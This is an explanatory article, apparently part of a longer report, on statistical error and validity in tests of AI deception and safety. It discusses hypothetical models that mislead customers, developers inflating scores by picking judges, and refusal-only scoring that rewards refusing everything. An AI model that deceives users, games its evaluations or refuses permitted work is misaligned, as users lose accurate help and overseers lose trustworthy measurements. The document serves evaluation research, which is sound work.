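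Statistical agencies report on both sampling error and other errors because a larger sample reduces only the sampling error. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects payroll data from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies each month. Its *Employment Situation Technical Note* puts the 90% confidence interval for the monthly change in employment at plus or minus 122,000 jobs, so an estimated rise of 50,000 is compatible with anything from a fall of 72,000 to a rise of 172,000. The note also lists errors that this interval leaves out, such as jobs at new firms that the survey has not yet found. Once a year the bureau compares its estimate with a full count from unemployment insurance records and treats the gap as "a rough proxy for total survey error". Over the previous ten years the gap averaged 0.2% of employment. Alignment researchers have no full count, so they must estimate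 the total error from its parts.

### The standard error of a percentage

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its average over many repetitions of the measurement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for AI tests. For a failure rate p on n items:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 12% on 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 9% to 15%. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

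The formula assumes that the results are independent of each other. The 500 prompts violate this, because every template has ten variants. If the model hides a fault in the gearbox, it will probably hide one in the brakes too, so the second prompt adds little information. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview ten people in one village. They allow for it with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, takes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

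design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two items from the same template. If ρ is 0, the variants give as much information as unrelated prompts. If ρ is 1, all ten variants of a template give the same result, so the 500 prompts give only as much information as 50 unrelated ones. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 135 unrelated ones. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.92, the square root of 3.7. The 95% margin of error therefore rises from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points at a failure rate of 10%, and from 2.8 to 5.5 at the 12% rate in the example.

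The 0.3 is an assumption, but Miller's results suggest it is realistic. His results come from capability tests whose questions fall into natural groups. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error, ignoring groups | Standard error, allowing for groups | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
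| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 0.3 |

The last column is not from Miller. It is rough because it comes from solving the design-effect formula for ρ with the average group size as m. MGSM has ten items per group, like the deception templates. Ten variants of a used-car conversation could be more or less alike than ten translations of a mathematics problem, and this can only be determined from the results.

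Adding variants of the same templates soon stops making the score much more precise. With ρ = 0.3, 50 templates can never give more precision than 167 unrelated prompts, however many variants the researcher adds. A dataset of 100 templates with five variants each has 500 prompts and gives as much precision as 227 unrelated ones. So a researcher who wants a more precise score should write new templates.

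The European Social Survey, which covers attitudes across many countries, requires an effective sample of at least 1,500 people per country after allowing for design effects, or 800 in the smallest countries (Laaksonen, 2015). A standard for alignment datasets could likewise set a minimum effective number of items, though this is our own suggestion. With ten variants per template and ρ = 0.3, a dataset would need 5,550 prompts to reach an effective 1,500.

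These corrections need about 50 groups, according to a rule of thumb cited in *GYROval*, and the 50 templates just meet it. With only 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8–12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas for any dataset with fewer than a few hundred items. It finds that the version for grouped questions can fail too, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. When failures are rare, the interval can extend below zero, as it does for the 500 prompts at a failure rate of 2%, where the corrected margin is 2.4 points.

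### Total evaluation error

Two laboratories could run the same 500 prompts on the same model and get different scores because they chose different judges or worded the judge's instructions differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes such choices in a framework called total evaluation error. The framework adapts total survey error, which survey statisticians use to add up all the errors in a survey, including those that don't come from sampling.

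The framework splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into separate parts. In simplified form, with N items, M judges, V wordings of the judge's instructions and R repeats of each grading:

variance = A/N + B/M + C/V + D/(N × M) + E/(V × M) + F/(N × V × M × R)

| Term | What varies | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Items | Some prompts tempt the model more than others | More items |
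| B | Judges' overall strictness | One judge flags 10% of answers and another 15% | More judges |
| C | Wording of the instructions | "Misleading" catches more answers than "false" | More wordings |
| D | Judges' views of particular items | Two judges both flag 12%, but flag different answers | More items or more judges |
| E | Judges' reactions to the wording | A new wording makes one judge stricter and leaves another unchanged | More wordings or more judges |
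| F | Chance | A judge changes its grade on a second run | More of anything |

Messing's full model also covers temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. It treats the choice of judge as fixed and handles sensitivity to that choice separately. Term B above instead treats judges as draws from a pool of judges that someone might reasonably use. This is simpler and suits a reader who doesn't know why the researcher picked a particular judge.

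Terms B, C and E do not shrink as the dataset grows. An ordinary standard error leaves them out, so adding items narrows the interval around a value that may be several points off. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items rises.

### The AILuminate demonstration

Messing tried the framework on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 hazard categories. A panel of AI models grades the answers. Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the graders, and chance variation in the tested system's answers. In their experience, the graders' mistakes were the largest source.

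The top grade allows at most 0.1% of answers to break the rules. At that rate, the ordinary standard error for 12,000 prompts is only 0.03 percentage points. But 0.1% of 12,000 is 12 answers, so a panel that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would put a system at the limit even if every answer were safe.

For the demonstration, Messing took 36 prompts, three from each category, and gave them to four systems, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Excluding three refusals, this produced 141 answers. Three AI judges graded each answer as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

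About 94% of the grades were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most answers. Almost all the disagreement was about a few borderline answers. The largest share of the variance, 43.9%, came from judges disagreeing about particular answers (term D). The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. Rewording the judge's instructions would therefore do little to make the score more precise.

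The ordinary standard error was 43% smaller than the full one. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 80% of the time with the ordinary error and 93% with the full one. When judges rated political ideology on a scale, the ordinary intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time.

Messing also calculated the cost of reducing the standard error. In the cheapest design, one judge grades each of the 141 answers once, using one wording. Using three judges and three wordings cost nine times as much and cut the standard error by 49%. The complete experiment cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 3%. At the experiment's average price, the design with three judges and three wordings comes to about 30 cents, so cost is a weak reason to use a single judge for short answers like these. Grading long records of agents at work would cost more.

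The variance shares are less solid than the general finding. When Messing reran the analysis with three of the strongest judges, term D rose to 60.6% of the variance, and the same comparison gives the original panel's share as 23.8%, not 43.9%. On a different scale, better suited to rare events, the 44% becomes 87%. The analysis also has a grouping problem like that of the templates, because the 141 answers respond to only 36 prompts and the model has a term for the hazard category but none for the shared prompt. If answers to the same prompt tend to get the same grade, even the full standard error is too small. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons, though the findings are unfavorable to its benchmark.

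### More items or more judges?

The best way to reduce a score's variance depends on how the judges disagree. In the AILuminate demonstration, the judges had similar overall rates but differed on particular answers. Such differences partly cancel out over many items, so doubling the number of items reduced the variance by 38.7%, more than any other single change. Using only one judge increased the variance by 106%.

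The next example uses invented figures for judges who differ in overall strictness. The item variance (A) is 0.04 and the judge variance (B) is 0.002, and we ignore the other terms. With this judge variance, a judge's overall rate typically lies about 4.5 percentage points above or below the average judge's.

| Items | Judges | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.04/500 + 0.002/1 = 0.00208 | 4.6 points |
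| 5,000 | 1 | 0.04/5,000 + 0.002/1 = 0.00201 | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 3 | 0.04/500 + 0.002/3 = 0.00075 | 2.7 points |

Adding two judges cuts the standard error by 40% here, while adding 4,500 prompts barely changes it. But with 500 prompts, reaching a standard error of one point would take 100 judges. At that stage, it makes more sense to use human graders to find out which judges are too strict.

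The formula also wrongly treats the judges as independent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Three judges from one company are therefore a bit like three variants of one template. Averaging also doesn't remove systematic grading errors that all the judges share, which only comparison with careful human grades can reveal.

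A developer who compares two models with the same judge can ignore the judge's overall strictness, because it affects both scores equally. But the judge may still be harder on one model than other judges would be. Anand measured this bias with about 350,000 gradings on benchmarks of general chatbot quality, which do not test alignment. Adding items does not remove the bias, so it limits the reliability of a single judge's scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, two judges with 30 items did as well as one judge with 77 at a target reliability of 0.75. One judge could not reach the conventional target of 0.8 with any number of items.

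The ceiling depends heavily on how the judge grades. With a generic 0–5 scale, MT-Bench needed 18 judges to reach 0.8 with 30 items. With its own instructions, a 1–10 scale and some reference answers, it needed three. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, one judge was enough, although an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second. A deception test could use the same method and ask which of two answers misleads the customer more. That would rank models well, but it wouldn't show a regulator how often each model deceives. Anand did not test yes-or-no verdicts against a rubric, which the 500 prompts use, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

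Leaving the judge unspecified also lets developers inflate their scores. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten set-ups and reports the best score. With variances like those in the AILuminate demonstration, this raised the score by about six percentage points without any change to the model. Specifying the judge and its instructions in advance would prevent this.

### The fixed dataset and the wider class

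Two models can score 12% on the same 500-prompt dataset for different reasons. Model A deceives the user on the same 60 prompts every time, while Model B has a 12% chance of deceiving the user on each prompt. If a researcher runs the test again with the same prompts, A scores exactly 12% and B's score moves by about 1.45 points. If they write 500 new prompts instead, both scores will move by about that much, even if the new prompts share no templates.

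*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in the dataset, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but their standard errors differ. The ordinary formula is right for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary by the report's publisher, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two models may therefore differ clearly on the fixed dataset but not on the wider class of items.

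Repeating each prompt helps to separate the two. Ten runs would cut B's standard error for the wider class from 1.45 to 0.46 points. They would not reduce A's, which comes entirely from the researcher's choice of prompts. Miller considers an intermediate case, in which the chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two runs then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The researcher has to average the runs for each prompt before calculating the standard error. Counting ten runs of 500 prompts as 5,000 independent results would repeat the mistake with the templates. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between prompts.

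Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which is standard in other fields but rarely used by AI evaluators. Its simplest form is the Rasch model from exam design, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items, with the added assumption that item difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. Evaluators can use the model's estimate of how widely the difficulties spread to calculate how much the score would vary with new items from the same distribution.

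They applied it to 22 models on three capability tests. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. It also separated inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. The models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, but on the group about tables of data they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions. A and B differ in the same way on a deception test, which matters for safety because a developer can study the 60 prompts that trigger A's deception, whereas B might deceive anyone.

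The narrower intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions. A bell-shaped spread of difficulty is reasonable for science questions, but it may fit an alignment dataset badly if the AI model passes nearly every item every time and fails a handful every time. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and an evaluator who uses it on alignment data should report those checks.

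### When are the items a random sample?

Any standard error for the wider class of questions depends on Miller's explicit assumption that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". In most cases they were not. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 17.1% used random or stratified sampling, while 27.0% used convenience sampling, or material already at hand. One of its examples is a capability test that reuses problems from an exam taken without calculators. The exam writers chose easy numbers, so the score doesn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

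Sometimes the items really are drawn at random, as when a developer samples its own logs of conversations or a program fills the slots of a template at random from long lists of cars and faults. Ghosh and colleagues drew AILuminate's practice set and its official set at random from the same pool of prompts, so results on one can be used to estimate results on the other precisely. In each case, the standard error applies only to the source from which the items were drawn. For AILuminate, that source is a pool of prompts that three suppliers wrote to order, not everything that people might ask a chatbot.

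The 500 prompts were not sampled from a larger population. Eurostat limits its sampling-error indicator to probability samples and other procedures that allow the calculation, so on a strict reading the researcher should not report a sampling error. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) offers some support for this. It treats the fixed set as the right target when someone compares two models on the same problems, because a repeat of the comparison would use those problems again. Readers may also take "12%, plus or minus 5.5" as a statement about real customers.

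But leaving the margin out would be worse, because a reader who sees only the 12% will probably generalise from it anyway. The margin of 5.5 points at least shows how far the score could move if someone wrote 50 more templates of the same kind, and real conversations could well differ by more. The researcher can report the error for the fixed dataset first, then the larger margin with a label such as "if these templates were a random draw from similar ones".

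Even the larger figure leaves out differences between writers. One researcher wrote all 50 templates, with one idea of what deception looks like, and we can't calculate from one person's prompts how much another person's would differ. Having a second writer work from the same definition, without seeing the first set, would give some idea of the difference. Messing makes the same point about coverage error, the mismatch between the target population and the source of the items: a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech can still measure other kinds of toxicity very precisely.

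### What users need in order to compute the error

Most published results do not allow these calculations. In Anand's audit of papers that use an AI judge to compare systems, only 46–67% reported any uncertainty, depending on how the papers were coded, and about one in five stated whether the evaluation was repeated. The people who write a dataset can fix part of this by reporting which items belong together, since only they know.

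The European Social Survey's *ESS10 sampling guidelines* (2023) require each national team to deliver a sample design data file, which records the stratum and sampling unit of every person in the sample. The survey does not release a country's data without this file. The equivalent for the 500 prompts would be one extra column with each prompt's template number. MLCommons already collects something similar, since its suppliers have to hand over the templates when they generate prompts from a seed.

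| To compute | Users need |
|---|---|
| The design effect | The template, writer and source of every item, as code numbers |
| Whether two models differ | Each model's result on every item |
| The effect of the judge | Grades from at least two judges on the same answers, with their versions and instructions |
| The effect of chance | The separate results of repeated runs |
| A correction for grading mistakes | How often the judge and human graders agreed, as counts |
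| The effect of missing answers | The number of items with no usable answer or grade |

Publishing the results for each item only requires a larger file, and these results matter most when someone compares models. Suppose two models score 12% and 20% on the 500 prompts, with the design effect of 3.7. If a user has only the two percentages, the margin on the 8-point difference is 8.7 points, so the models might be equally deceptive. With results for each item, the user can subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt, which removes the variation due to prompts that are hard for both. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, and the design effect is the same for the differences, the margin falls to 6.2 points and the difference is clear.

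Software can hide problems with repeats and missing answers. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty replies without any warning. Eurostat has a standard indicator for missing responses, the unit non-response rate, and a dataset's creators could ask everyone who reports a score to include it. In Messing's demonstration, the rate would be 3 out of 144, or 2%.

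Eurostat also wants the standard error to include the effect of any correction for misclassification. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides intervals that do this for AI judges. They include the uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labelled answers used to estimate the judge's error rates. Users need the counts to compute such an interval, because "90% agreement" could mean 9 answers out of 10 or 900 out of 1,000.

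The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) already call for researchers to justify how they selected a benchmark's problems, to discuss the consequences if the selection was not random, and to report the spread of ratings for each item along with the averages. Developers of an alignment dataset could also run a small pilot. Messing estimates that 30 items with two wordings and three repeats, about 180 gradings for less than a dollar, are enough to show which source of error is the largest, although measuring disagreement between judges takes at least a second judge. The developers could then publish the estimated variances with the dataset, so that later users could work out how many items and judges they need before paying for any. Developers who keep their items secret can publish these figures too, because none of them reveals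 the text of a prompt.

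## Does the dataset measure the behaviour it is named after?

A small margin of error does not show that the 500 prompts test deception. If most of them test whether a model can read an inspection report, adding templates and judges will only measure that reading ability more precisely. Statistical agencies treat part of this problem as relevance and coverage, and psychologists treat another part as construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is named after.

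### Relevance and coverage in official statistics

Eurostat's template for quality reports divides relevance into user needs, user satisfaction and completeness. The reporting office names its main groups of users and what they want the figures for, explains how it found out whether they were satisfied, and compares what it publishes with what they need or what the law requires. By analogy, whoever wrote the 500 prompts would name the intended users, ask them what they need, and list the kinds of deception the dataset leaves out.

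Checking a dataset for completeness requires a list of what it should cover, which European statisticians often take from a regulation. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built such a list for harmful requests. They sorted every risk category they found in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies into 314 narrow categories and 45 broader ones, then compared three earlier benchmarks with the 45. HarmBench covered 12 of them (27%), HEx-PHI covered 23 (51%), and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32 (71%). All three omitted non-consensual nudity, attempts to keep people from voting, and automated decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan.

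Any dataset author could do this check in a few days. But the result depends on the list, and this list isn't neutral. "Disrupting social order" appears only in Chinese rules, so a benchmark loses a point for omitting something that many users would not want it to test. The list also includes only risks that a regulator or a company has already thought of. A category can also count as covered even if the benchmark's test items for it are poor.

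Users interested in one kind of risk, such as an employer worried about automated hiring, need more than an overall score. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, refused 89% of the risky requests in their dataset, the highest rate of the 22 models they tested. But it refused fewer than 20% of the requests to decide who should get a job or a home.

What a dataset leaves out can also bias its overall score. Survey statisticians calculate the bias from coverage error as follows:

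bias = share of the population left out × (rate among those covered − rate among those left out)

Suppose the 50 templates resemble 60% of the conversations in which a business has a reason to mislead a customer, and the model deceives in 12% of those. In the other 40%, which include long negotiations and complaints about refunds, it deceives in 30%. The true rate is 19.2%, so the bias is 0.4 × (12 − 30) = −7.2 percentage points. Writing more prompts from the same templates would not reduce the bias. The researcher can't calculate it without knowing the 30%, but the formula shows that the gaps most worth checking are large ones where the model probably behaves differently.

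### Defining deception

Statisticians who measure unemployment seldom have to define it. Under the International Labour Organization's definition, people are unemployed if they have no work, are available for work and are looking for it, so those who have given up looking don't count. Critics dispute that choice, but it is explicit, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes broader rates that include some of these people. The agencies largely take such definitions for granted in their quality frameworks, which require an office to document its concepts and follow international standards. That is good advice when the standards exist.

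No such standard exists for deception. Under the rubric for the 500 prompts, any answer that would leave the user with a false belief counts as deceptive, which covers at least three cases. The model may have correctly identified a fault and lied about it. It may tell a half-truth, such as "the car passed most of its checks". Or it may have misread the inspection report and made an honest mistake.

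Suppose the 60 flagged answers contain 25 plain falsehoods, 20 half-truths and 15 misreadings. The score is 12% if all of them count, 9% without the misreadings, and 5% if only plain falsehoods count. The choice of definition can change the score by seven points, more than the 95% margin of error of 5.5 points. All three definitions are defensible, so the researcher could publish all three figures, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does with several unemployment rates. The judge would then have to label the kind of answer as well as whether it is deceptive.

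### Rules from psychological testing

Psychologists have worked on this problem for longer because they measure traits, such as personality and intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. Their main rulebook in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly published the 2014 edition. The *Standards* treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, not of the test itself. For example, a typing test may be valid for hiring typists but not for choosing managers. A researcher who follows the *Standards* would therefore not call the 500 prompts "a validated dataset" without saying what they are validated for.

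The *Standards* describe five kinds of evidence that can support an interpretation. The *Standards* concern tests that people take, so the right-hand column is an analogy.

| Kind of evidence | What it would mean for the 500 prompts |
|---|---|
| Test content | The templates cover every kind of deception in the definition, and nothing else |
| Response processes | The model misleads the customer because of the dealer's instruction, and not because it misread the report |
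| Internal structure | Models that deceive on one template tend to deceive on the others |
| Relations to other variables | Scores agree with other tests of deception more than with tests of mathematics |
| Consequences of testing | Developers who train for a better score get a more honest model, and not one that only behaves well in used-car conversations |

The *Standards* also name two ways for an interpretation to fail. A test may miss part of the concept ("construct underrepresentation"), as with the missing refund complaints, or something unrelated to the concept may affect the scores ("construct-irrelevant variance"), as with the misread inspection reports. Construct underrepresentation resembles what survey statisticians call coverage error, but what is missing is part of a concept rather than members of a population. A dataset could contain every real conversation from last month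 and still miss the kind of deception that a regulator has in mind.

The traditions are useful at different stages. The testing rules help the researcher decide what would count as evidence that the prompts test deception. The agencies' rules help later, when someone has to say which users and conversations the score is for and keep reporting it the same way. Official statisticians also have more experience with figures that several groups want to use for different purposes.

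AIR-Bench's score shows why the testing rules are needed. Its main measure is the refusal rate, and its general scoring rule gives no credit for helping with a risky request, even with an ethical disclaimer. But Zeng and colleagues say that the prompts about screening job applicants assess whether the model adds adequate disclaimers. If an adequate disclaimer is the right behaviour, a score that counts only refusals doesn't measure it. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, although Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal.

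A standard accuracy check would not reveal this problem. Five of the researchers graded 1,716 answers by hand, and the judge model's agreement with them was 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that the judge applies the rule as the researchers do, but not that the rule is right.

### What reviews of existing benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Most of them test capabilities, so its findings apply only loosely to alignment. According to the researchers' summary, roughly half of the benchmarks test abstract concepts such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half justify the claim that they measure what they should, and 38% reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which were designed for another purpose.

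A 2026 review of 210 AI safety benchmarks is closer to the subject. The reviewers searched the main machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences, and a preprint library, for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related word in the title or abstract. They read the papers in batches. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 showed no new patterns, and they stopped at 210. One reviewer recorded the features of each benchmark and another checked the result.

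| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of items | 89% (186) |
| Relies mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail | 79% |
| Tests a single exchange, with no follow-up | 68% (143) |
| Does not state which risks it leaves out | 66% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework or outside standard | 38% (79) |
| Distinguishes between levels of harm | 17% (36) |

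The figure of 66% is probably the easiest to improve, since stating what a dataset leaves out takes a paragraph. A more serious problem with the 500 prompts is that each is a single exchange. A salesperson rarely deceives a customer in one sentence, and a test with no follow-up questions can't show whether the model, when pressed, corrects a half-truth or adds another. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives the same result for a white lie about delivery dates as for a lie about the brakes. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of harm, only 14 give a principled reason for the levels.

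The reviewers also sort risks by whether researchers know about them and whether they understand them. A set of prompts that people have already used to get around a model's rules tests a risk that is both known and understood. Fixed tests like this suit those risks, but they can't reveal kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

The percentages are not estimates for all safety benchmarks. The reviewers stopped when no new patterns appeared, a method from qualitative research that is good at finding the kinds of problem that exist but less good at measuring how common they are. They call their counts indicative. They also define safety broadly enough to include privacy, fairness and resistance to attack, so the list includes some items outside alignment.

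The reviewers applied their 37-point checklist to AIR-Bench and its list of risks. It fully met 7 points, partly met 15 and failed 15. It did well on comparing its coverage with earlier benchmarks and saying whose values define harm, but badly on finding new risks, reporting uncertainty and showing how its scores relate to real use. A dataset can therefore look unusually complete and still give users little idea of what will happen in practice. It can also lose its usefulness quickly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that too many models score near the top for their scores to distinguish them.

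### Honesty or general ability?

A more capable model reads inspection reports better, so it will make fewer mistakes that the judge counts as deception. Its score on the 500 prompts will improve even if it is no more honest. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested how common this problem was across safety benchmarks. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of dozens of models on ordinary capability tests.
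2. Find the weighted average of those scores that best spreads the models out. This average, which statisticians call the first principal component, serves as a measure of general capability.
3. Calculate how strongly it correlates with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

*Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

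*Safetywashing* recommends measures of safety that researchers can separate from general capability. A post by the same researchers, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, gives the example of truthfulness tests, which may mix knowing the answer, saying what one believes, and having the right degree of confidence. The post advises researchers to test honesty or confidence separately, and to report how any new safety test they propose correlates with capability.

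A high correlation with capability does not prove that a test is bad. The companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them honest, in which case even a valid test of honesty would correlate with capability. The correlation also depends on which models and capability tests are included. The 2024 results come from models of that time. The strongest models of 2026 seldom misread a short inspection report, so this particular problem should be smaller for them, though it may return when the document is 300 pages long.

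*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a more formal version of the same idea, on capability tests. It draws on a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Tests of the same thing should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). Statisticians express this with a latent factor model, in which an unobserved trait partly determines each score. In its simplest form, with scores on a standard scale:

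score of model i on test j = λⱼ × fᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the model's level of the trait, λⱼ is how strongly test j reflects it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. If two tests share only the trait, their correlation is the product of their λs.

Two deception tests can agree only because both track general capability. Suppose models' scores on the 500 prompts correlate at 0.64 with their scores on another deception test, and the two sets of scores correlate with general capability at 0.85 and 0.75. Capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.64 (0.85 × 0.75) between the tests, so their agreement is no evidence that they share anything else. Researchers who report only convergent validity, the correlation between tests meant to measure the same thing, would miss this.

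Correlations between tests are also less informative for AI models than for people. A psychologist can test thousands of people, but an AI researcher may have only 20 models. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even that interval is too narrow, because models from the same company resemble each other.

A control condition, in which the model gets the same conversation without the dealer's instruction to close the sale, may therefore be more useful. Suppose two models both score 12% with the instruction, but without it one scores 10% and the other 1%. The instruction adds only 2 points for the first model, so most of its misleading answers probably come from misreading or carelessness. It adds 11 points for the second, which clearly can read the report but misleads the customer when told to close the sale. This check works even with a single model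 and requires only another 500 answers. A large increase doesn't show that the model intends to deceive, but it does rule out misreading or carelessness as the main explanation.

### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Half of the 500 prompts might be about selling things and half about reporting on work. If the model deceives in 20% of the sales prompts and 4% of the work prompts, the score is 12%. But if 90% of the relevant conversations in real use are about work, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%, less than half the original score. Survey statisticians routinely weight results this way when a sample contains too many people of one kind.

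The review of 210 safety benchmarks recommends the same step for harmful requests. Its formula multiplies the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. The shares come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million conversations gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish them. A moderation program from OpenAI labelled 5.93% of the material as sexual, 0.79% as violent, 0.70% as harassment, 0.14% as hateful and 0.05% as related to self-harm.

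The next table uses these shares with invented failure rates for two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, sexual content | 2% | 20% |
| Failure rate, self-harm | 20% | 2% |
| Plain average | 11% | 11% |
| Sexual-content failures per 10,000 requests | 11.9 | 118.6 |
| Self-harm failures per 10,000 requests | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| All failures per 10,000 requests | 12.9 | 118.7 |

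The plain averages are equal, but Model B fails about nine times as often in use. The reviewers' main argument for the weighting is that models with similar scores can differ this much. But Model A fails ten times as often as Model B when someone asks about self-harm. If one of those failures does more than about 119 times as much damage as an explicit story, Model A is the worse model. Weighting by frequency alone makes rare, serious failures almost disappear from the total, so a safety dataset should report failure rates by category next to any weighted total.

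Statistical offices recompute totals, compare figures that should match and look for changes of unit before they publish. A routine check of this kind is enough to find an error in at least one version of the reviewers' own table. The formula multiplies two columns and gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, but that version prints other values.

The WildChat figures don't quite match either. Zhao and colleagues report that the moderation program flagged 6.05% of users' messages and that 88.51% of those were sexual. That makes 5.4% of users' messages, compared with 5.93% in the table. It is unclear whether the table counts users' messages, the chatbot's replies or both, which may explain the gap. With 5.4%, Model B would have about 107 failures per 10,000 requests instead of 119, so the comparison would hardly change.

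In a third and more important example, the reviewers estimate that copyright violations have an expected cost of about $10,000 a year for a small platform with 1,000 daily users. Their multiplication is right, but for the cost of one lawsuit they use $31,591, the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, where most awards lie between $345 and $2.9 million. A few huge awards pull the average far above the middle. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the average is about 13 times as high, and the expected cost is nearer to $130,000 a year. The reviewers say they wanted a typical case and only the right order of magnitude, but an expected cost has to include the rare expensive cases.

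The larger uncertainty is whether the shares are right, which none of these checks can show. Zhao and colleagues also ran a second program, Detoxify, which flagged 8.12% of users' messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both programs. When the researchers read messages that only one program had flagged, most were toxic, so each program misses many toxic messages. The share flagged depends even more on where the conversations come from. OpenAI's program flagged 3.08% of users' messages in a sample from another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT. The share in WildChat is about twice that in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 38 times that in ShareGPT.

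### Can logs of real use replace a list of situations?

An alignment dataset can be weighted by real use even without a complete list of the situations in its target population. Survey statisticians rarely have a perfect list either, and work with one that covers most of the population and has known gaps. Logs of real conversations can serve as a partial list of this kind. This addresses the basic objection that, without a complete list, the target population and any weights are fictions.

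Researchers already sample from such logs. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removed some groups, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random to study how conversations go wrong, so every remaining conversation had a known chance of selection. A researcher could study deception the same way by drawing a sample, picking out the conversations in which the model had a reason to mislead someone, and turning those into templates.

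The result would represent only the people who used the logged service. Zhao and colleagues offered their service on a website for AI developers, so they expect people from the technology industry to be overrepresented. Users needed no account, which may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. A few users can also dominate a log. In this one, the most common prompt for getting around the model's rules, which asks for explicit stories, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 internet addresses.

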